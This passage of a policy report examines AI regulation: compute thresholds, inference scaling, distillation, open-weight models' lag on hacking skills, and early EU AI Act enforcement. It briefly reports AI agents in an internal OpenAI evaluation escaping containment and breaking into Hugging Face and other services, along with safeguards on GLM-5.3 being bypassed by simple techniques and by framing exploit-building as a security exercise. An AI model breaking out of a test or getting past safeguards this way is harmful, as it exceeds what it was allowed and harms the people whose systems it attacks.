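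Heim and Koessler accept most of the second objection. They write that risk also depends on factors other than capability, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can cope with an attack. They reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that passes the threshold has to notify the Commission, test its model and report serious incidents, but it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Compute can therefore be a good way to choose which models to test even if it is a poor measure of risk. The primer also stated that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. But by Heim and Koessler's count, one developer had already reported a model above the EU threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it too.

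Using training compute only to decide which models to test is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a test can clear them. It does less to answer the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because models below the threshold are not tested. Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual. In September 2024, two months after the date of their figures, OpenAI released o1, which improved on its predecessors mainly by means other than more training compute.

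### More computation at the time of use

Running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes computation. Models such as o1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when allowed to write more. This computation happens after training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

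effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Ord imagines a language model that uses 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The model then gets 10,000 times the usual computation for each task, an increase of four orders of magnitude. The rule counts each of those as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, which gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A model trained with a tenth of the European threshold would then roughly match one trained with a hundred times the threshold.

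The 0.7 is approximate. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference was equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude more training, so the equivalent in his example could be from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Many methods of using extra inference also stop improving results beyond some point, though Ord noted that laboratories were quickly finding better methods. The benefit is greatest for tasks that take people a long time and tasks whose solutions can be checked, such as programming. Breaking into a computer network has both properties, which fits the finding that Claude Mythos Preview attacked networks better with more tokens.

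Using 10,000 times as much computation for inference costs about 10,000 times as much for every task. That makes it impractical for someone who wants to send millions of fraudulent emails, but it may not deter someone who needs only one successful attack.

Adding inference to the threshold would not easily fix the problem. The developer finishes training before anyone knows how much computation users will use, and the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave more borderline cases. Existing rules have not changed in this direction. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the main compute thresholds in Europe and America do not account for inference.

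### Small models that learn from large ones

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. This method is called distillation. The student learns from the teacher's detailed predictions as well as from ordinary text, so it gets more information from each example. In an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's measured ability with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. But DistilBERT is a small language model from 2019, and a student that keeps 97 percent of its teacher's reading skill might keep much less of the teacher's hacking skill.

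Distillation is now common at the largest companies. Meta, for example, used it to help train the smaller "student" models in its Llama 4 series from a much larger "teacher" called Behemoth. A regulator who counts only the student's training compute will underestimate what the student can do. But if the regulator adds the teacher's compute, every student of a very large model will exceed the threshold, even a tiny one that can only summarise emails.

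The same difficulty arises when one model writes training text for another. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, according to Epoch AI. The European rule counts this compute toward a model's training compute, whereas the revoked American order did not. Neither counts the compute used to train GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the text.

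### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. The later stages mostly adjusted a model's style and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, with large gains for little compute.

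Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1 at its highest setting, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent extra training compute. OpenAI has not confirmed this. o1 scored 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions, up from 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on competition mathematics, up from 50 percent. Some of this gain came from longer reasoning at the time of use, so the comparison overstates the effect of the extra training alone. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provides clearer evidence. Its R1-Zero model scored 10 percent on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

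Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later stages usually took about 1 percent as much. That recommendation is now outdated. The European rule works better because it also counts the later stages, but it counts every operation equally, although one used to train a model to reason may add far more ability than one used to train it to predict text.

The best-known model to escape a proposed threshold this way is o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that OpenAI released alongside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that month. Research published by Microsoft put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though the figure may be wrong. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*,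 gives about 15 trillion tokens as typical for leading models of the time. On those assumptions, pre-training o1-mini took

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is less than a tenth of the Californian threshold but almost exactly at the European one. A lower threshold might therefore have caught it.

The o1-mini case shows that a compute threshold can miss one of the most capable models of its day, but it doesn't show that one missed a catastrophically dangerous model. No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises until April 2025, seven months after o1-mini came out.

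### Missing dangerous models and catching harmless ones

A filter can select harmless models or miss dangerous ones, and these mistakes have different consequences. In an invented example, developers release 1,000 general-purpose models, of which ten are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 50 models for testing, including eight of the dangerous ones. The regulator wastes some effort on 42 harmless models and misses two dangerous ones, but avoids testing the other 948 harmless models.

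Now suppose that better training methods spread and only five of the dangerous models are above the threshold. The regulator still tests 50 models, but it misses the other five dangerous ones. It could not detect the change from its own records, because it has no test results for models below the threshold.

A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold, and describes the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered it. But by the same proposal's estimate, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, compared with about 30 above 10²⁵ that spring. For biological models, where data matter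 more than compute, even the American order's separate threshold of 10²³ left gaps.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer above the compute threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one because of its capabilities, data or number of users. Caputo doubts that such designations will work well in practice, because the AI Office has few staff and cannot evaluate every general-purpose model. The threshold is therefore likely to act as the real cutoff, even though the law calls it a presumption. He thinks officials have relied on knowing which handful of companies to watch, and that this will stop working if many more companies can build leading models.

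### A growing number of models

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep training larger ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. They projected that the world's total AI computation would grow about fourfold a year, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

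| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The latest actual count Kumar and Manning cite, from April 2025, is about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Their forecast could be too low, because they used a database of notable models that probably misses some, and because companies that modify a large model may also acquire duties. It could also be too high, because Europe would not regulate a model available only in China. The counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within their method's intervals, but this was a weak test because they had used data from the same years to build the method.

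A regulator's workload depends on how many new models arrive each year. In the median forecast, developers add 22 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. If a proper examination of each model takes one specialist ten months, the regulator needs about 18 specialists in 2025 and 40 in 2028. With a fixed staff of 20, it could examine only half of the new models in 2028, or spend half as long on each. It would also receive incident reports about a growing number of older models.

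A regulator could avoid this by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. The threshold would then cover about 15 new models a year, and the same examinations would need 12 or 13 specialists, a number that would hardly change over time. But a dangerous model would fall out of scope as soon as others became much larger, even though it would be no safer. Kumar and Manning therefore think the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position at the frontier.

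Heim and Koessler favour revising compute thresholds regularly and see reasons to move them in either direction. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let more small developers reach it, which is a reason to raise it, as would be evidence that models at that level are harmless.

### Capability tests, users and company size

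Every alternative to compute has a drawback in how easily it can be measured, when it can be measured, or how well it tracks risk. Heim and Koessler ranked possible measures in what they call a first pass, based on their judgement rather than data. The first three rows below follow their ranking. They did not rank company size, so the last row draws on Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

| Trigger | Measurability | When it is known | Fit to risk |
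|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, except in borderline cases | Estimate before training, exact figure before release | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium; needs experts, and cannot prove that an ability is absent | After training, before release | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High once people use the product | Mostly after release | High for accidents and everyday harm, low for theft or harm before release |
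| Company size, by research spending | Fairly high, from accounts and budgets | Before training | High for the conduct of leading developers, low for small firms |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know, but they are a poor way to decide which developers the law covers. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a developer acquires legal duties only when someone finds a dangerous ability in its model, it has a reason not to look. That reason disappears if the developer has to test because of its compute or its size, so the tests are better as a second stage.

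The number of users is a good guide to harms that grow with use, such as a chatbot's bad replies to distressed people. Europe's law on online platforms places extra duties on services that reach 45 million people a month. But user numbers don't help with harm that occurs before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation and had no customers, so a rule based on customer numbers would not have covered them. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to identify the most widely used models, and compute with capability tests to identify the most capable.

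### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law on the developer rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say legislators could instead count only spending on computing. They expect five to ten American companies to be at the frontier, and think this group will change more slowly than the technology.

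The proposal avoids most of the measurement problems above. It would cover OpenAI as a company, and therefore o1-mini, however much compute the model took to train. Coverage would not depend on how the company divided its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, or on whether a small model had learned from a large one. A regulator also would not have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. Instead, the company could report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it was training, storing or using, and separately before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

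Some dangers also come from how a company behaves rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that fails to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government steals and uses to build its own models. A dishonest employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large one, even though none of them passes a threshold alone. The Hugging Face incident was partly of this kind, since it involved hundreds of agents and a company's failure to contain its own evaluation.

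They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole because bad management can make its products unsafe overnight. The comparison with banks fits a model that a company runs on its own computers and keeps changing. It fits an open-weight model less well because, as with a drug, the developer has no control over the model after release.

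Entity-based regulation leaves open how strict the duties should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from public disclosure, through requirements for a chief risk officer or outside auditors, to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations undergo. They disagree on some details, but neither intends the scheme for narrow decision systems such as those that process insurance claims.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, because courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and the few firms at the frontier would find it hard to hide such a split. Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that dangerous models may come from developers far below the limit.

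Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost about $70 million at a favourable rental price for chips. A company could pay for 14 such runs in a year before reaching $1 billion. The estimate leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs, which can cost more than the final run. Even so, a firm with an annual budget of a few hundred million dollars could train a model above the Californian threshold and remain outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. University laboratories, which produce most biological models, would also be outside it.

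Open-weight models create a second gap. The law does not cover a small firm that publishes one, or the people who use it. It can require a large company to assess the risk before publishing a model, but it does not cover the thousands of people who may later alter that model and run it themselves.

One response is to combine triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a law that would cover everything a developer did once it had trained at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP or spent $100 million on the computing for one. This would cover a firm with a few hundred million dollars, but it would revive the arguments about how to count compute. It would also miss a capable model trained with less compute by a developer that had met neither threshold.

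Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models well behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms built such models, a second entity-based law might cover them. If the models spread widely, governments might consider restricting who could possess or use them, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They most confidently support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which helps no matter which model an attacker uses.

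## How long a dangerous capability stays with the largest systems

Testing the largest models can reveal a dangerous capability early, but a rule that restricts only those models controls the capability only until smaller models acquire it. The case for compute thresholds therefore depends partly on how long that takes. A regulator who watches a handful of companies can manage most of the problem if the delay is ten years, but gets little more than an early warning if it is six months.

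### Two effects of cheaper training

Better algorithms and data let developers get the same ability from less computation, and cheaper chips lower its price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two consequences. The "access effect" is that more people and companies can afford to train a model of a given ability. Kembery points out that some of them will be malicious. The "performance effect" is that every developer can build a better model on the same budget, so the richest can keep reaching new capabilities first.

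Suppose that training becomes three times as efficient every year. After two years, a university laboratory that can afford 10²⁴ FLOP can do what once took 9 × 10²⁴. A leading company starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and quadruples its computing each year, the same rate as the six-month doubling that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports for frontier training. After two years it trains with 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²⁸ at the original efficiency. The laboratory is closer to what the company could do at the start, but the company's advantage in computing has grown from 100-fold to 1,600-fold. New dangers would therefore keep appearing at the largest developers while older ones spread to everyone else.

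### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations

If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the time until it takes only 10²⁵ depends on the yearly gain in efficiency:

years for a tenfold fall = 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly gain)

For a threefold gain, the logarithm is 0.477, which gives 2.1 years. Estimates of the gain differ widely. The lowest in the table comes from Ho and colleagues, the next from Epoch AI, and the two highest from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI. The last column extends the calculation to 10²³ FLOP, roughly the training compute of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

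| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The highest rate is twenty times the lowest, but the waiting times differ by less than a factor of four. Even at the lowest rate, a capability would move from the Californian threshold down to the European one in about two years.

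Each estimate is also uncertain. Kembery reports that Ho and colleagues found the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, rounded to three in the table. Across the interval, a tenfold reduction would take 1.5 to 3.6 years. The last column is the most doubtful, because it assumes that the trend continues through three tenfold reductions and that a model so small can have the capability at all.

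Comparisons of individual models suggest that the compute needed for a given capability can fall even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148, with overlapping margins of error. By Epoch AI's compute estimates, GPT-5 was at more than six times the European threshold, while Kimi K2.5 was below it.

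A comparison of two models is not enough to establish a rate. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI may have used more computing than it needed. A developer that follows others can also learn from their published methods or train on their models' outputs, without paying for the work that went into either. But regulators care about how soon other developers have the capability, whether they work it out themselves or copy it.

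Comparing two models from the same company is less ambiguous. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used only about a quarter more compute to train DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, than DeepSeek-V3 a year earlier. The score rose from 133 to 146. Epoch AI also reports that the most advanced models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so DeepSeek nearly kept pace without much larger training runs. Part of the gain probably came from longer reasoning when the model is used, which doesn't count as training compute.

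Money may be a better guide than FLOP to who can train a model. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million. Under that projection, training an equally capable model five years later would cost about $70,000. All these trends concern general ability, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly.

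### How far open-weight models are behind

Most people who want a capability will wait for somebody to publish a model that has it rather than train one themselves. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, whose parameters the developers keep private. For each day from January to late May, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

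This test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up once it is plausibly ahead of the older model. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the delay grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the delay, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best models.

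The time open-weight models take to match closed ones has varied. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that, on 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the first closed model with the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a law that restricted publication only in the United States would have done little to lengthen the delay.

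In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the delay for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does from its compiled code. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. On the simulated corporate network with 32 steps, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

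AISI gives less weight to the result from the simulated networks because it had few of them. A model may also stall in a long attack because it plans badly, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. In 2025 AISI had measured delays of six to ten months, so the delay seemed to be getting shorter. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research had estimated 5.7 months from 291 hacking tasks. A fair estimate of the delay for cyber skills in 2026 is around half a year, and there is no firm evidence that it is shrinking.

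### From a data centre to a laptop

The leading open-weight models are themselves very large. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes even when stored at half a byte each. The 30-billion-parameter models that Puri studied need 15 gigabytes. Anyone can download Ergo, but most people would have to rent a server to run it. The delays measured so far are therefore shorter than the delay before a capability reaches a laptop.

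Epoch AI has measured the second delay for general ability. Its *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 analysis, which found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. A newer model allows a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and would take up about 18 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Epoch AI scores it at 144.9. About eleven months earlier, at the end of March 2025, the most capable model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6.

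The eleven-month lag is approximate, because the margin of error for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151, which is about nine months of progress at the frontier. The lag agrees with the earlier estimate and, more loosely, with Puri's figure of a tenfold yearly reduction in the model size needed for a given score. None of these figures measures hacking, where small models may be further behind if long attacks are harder to fit into a small model than short answers, as AISI's weaker results on networks would suggest.

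The period between publication and laptop use matters because someone else still owns the hardware. A cloud company that runs a large open-weight model for customers could watch for attacks and close accounts, but at present such safeguards may not offer much protection. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers to build attacks on a web browser. They described the task as a security exercise, which a criminal could also do, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

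### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who has written about frontier models with Fist, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She proposes using this time to prepare, since governments are unlikely to stop the capability from spreading. AISI similarly describes the delay in cyber skills as "preparation time" for defenders.

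The buffer is useful only if someone notices when it begins. A regulator that tests new frontier models can find a dangerous capability, warn the organisations most exposed to it, and ask the developer to give defenders access before the public gets it. It can then test each new open-weight model to learn how much time remains.

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and restricted to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic.

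Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access at first. General release followed within weeks. The buffer between the two announcements had lasted four to five months. To repair 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time, software maintainers would have had to fix more than 75 a day. Users would also have had to install each repair before it protected them.

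GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests on a component of the Chrome browser, building a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64 percent of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence is important, and it suggests a somewhat longer buffer. Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model could complete three of 13 multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen a similar progression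 in a closed model from December 2025. In a separate test of the model's ability to find flaws, it had used memorised code in about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, so such scores may overstate its skill with unfamiliar software.

A regulator watching training compute would have had little warning of GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stages after pre-training. GLM-5.2 had come out only two months earlier, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A regulator would have had to test GLM-5.3 to find out how much that gap had changed.

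Defenders can also fail to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to smaller systems. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Disputes in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

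Fixes can even help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could use this delay to attack each of six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing per version. Their preparation and experiments had cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed.

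Firefox now ships updates every week. If a correction becomes public at the start of a weekly cycle and an attacker needs two days to exploit it, users are exposed for the other five. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers release corrections faster and keep them private until they are ready to distribute. These changes take longer to organise than a single repair, so they are a good use of a buffer, and they would protect users whichever model an attacker uses.

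### Watch the frontier or build defences?

A short buffer can be a reason to scrutinise large models earlier. If a capability will be widely available in five months, a regulator that learns of it three months late has lost most of its time to respond. Defenders benefit from the performance effect because they can use a better model than most attackers have. Project Glasswing depended on this advantage and on Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to everyone.

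The same delay can be a reason to spend less effort on the largest models. A licence for a frontier model becomes less useful once people can download something similar, and the regulator may have no authority over the company that publishes it. Filters, backups and secure software will still be useful when the next model appears. Open-weight models may also help with defence. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

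Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned whether the buffer prevented much harm. In the autumn of 2026 he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's release. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but is less comfortable with it, and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

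GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws, so the calm in September does not show what a leak in April would have done. The October disclosures are also poor evidence of damage, because defenders find many flaws before any criminal uses them. Lambert notes that an attacker with a working method still has to reach a victim, for example by getting people to visit a particular website.

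For a given hazard, much depends on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose that the buffer is five months and that preparation, once complete, works. Without early testing, preparation begins only when the capability is already widely available:

| Time needed to prepare | Months exposed without early warning | Months exposed with early warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 |
| 5 months | 5 | 0 |
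| 24 months | 24 | 19 |

Early warning never saves more time than the length of the buffer. It saves little for a browser update, which is quick anyway. Five months' warning helps a hospital with old equipment but still leaves it exposed for more than a year and a half, so work on defences has to begin before any test finds the capability. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, similarly says that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

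The harm a single success could do also matters. If a widely available capability brought a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe each month, a five-month delay would avoid a risk of about one in 200, even if defenders did nothing with the time. That might justify restricting a model. The same delay would be worth much less for a hazard that causes steady, moderate losses, unless defenders used the time to reduce those losses permanently.

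The buffer exists only while a dangerous capability is limited to the largest systems. Small models can already write fraudulent emails and clone voices, so the buffer has ended for these uses, and testing the next frontier model will not restore it. A specialised biological model may have capabilities that the largest general-purpose systems never develop, in which case monitoring those systems gives no warning about what it can design. Frontier tests could still give warning of agents that help people operate such tools. Even then, half a year is little time to pass a law on DNA screening and get suppliers to comply.

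## How laws and agencies divide their attention, and why

By December 2026 the European Union was enforcing its rules for the largest AI models but had postponed its rules on software for hiring, credit and benefits until the end of 2027. American states were passing laws on both, usually separately. Britain had left legal powers with each sector's regulators and put most of its testing expertise in an institute that had none of those powers.

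### Two timetables in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system, such as a program that scores benefit claims, must manage the system's risks, keep technical records and design it so that a person can oversee it. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

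| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A listed use, whatever the size of the model | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or designation by the Commission |
| **Main enforcer** | National authorities in 27 countries | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| **Duties begin** | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2025 |
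| **Enforcement begins** | With the duties | 2 August 2026 |

European Union legislators had planned for the duties on listed uses and the enforcement against general-purpose models to begin on the same day, 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published nine days before that date, separated them. It gave suppliers in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure another 16 months, the National Law Review reports. Makers of medical devices and machinery that contain AI got an extra year.

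Public authorities that already use a high-risk system have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That is 17 years after the Dutch tax administration began scoring childcare-benefit claims. Data protection law applies in the meantime, as it did in the Dutch case. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have extra time, until August 2027, to comply with the rules for those models.

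A draft of the amendment from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, gives two reasons for the delay. The bodies that write technical standards were late, and many governments were late in setting up the authorities and procedures for checking systems. The late standards matter because the Act's duties are general. For example, a supplier has to make a system accurate enough for its purpose, and without a standard it has to guess which test will satisfy an inspector.

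Under the same amendment, it has been illegal in the EU since 2 December 2026 to sell or use AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Some of these programs are small, as DeepNude was. The EU is therefore still regulating small systems, but it has acted faster where a ban is enough and suppliers can comply without a technical standard.

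The amendment also made it easier for companies to process personal data to look for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies need such data to detect faults like the one in the health-cost program.

### The AI Office's first months

The Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Five days before these powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

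If examining a model takes one specialist ten months, 36 people can examine about 43 models a year, provided they do nothing else. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implied 32 new models above the European threshold in 2026. The unit therefore has about enough staff for routine examinations, with little time left for investigating incidents or for models below the threshold.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with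 particular incidents.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks their models carried out during tests. It may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests and is assessing the answers.

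Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to a model still in testing. A Commission official conceded that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to a legal fight.

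The duty to report incidents is also unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be one reason. The AI Office has strong formal powers, but it has not yet established that they cover the kind of incident that worried people most in 2026.

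### Frontier laws in three American states

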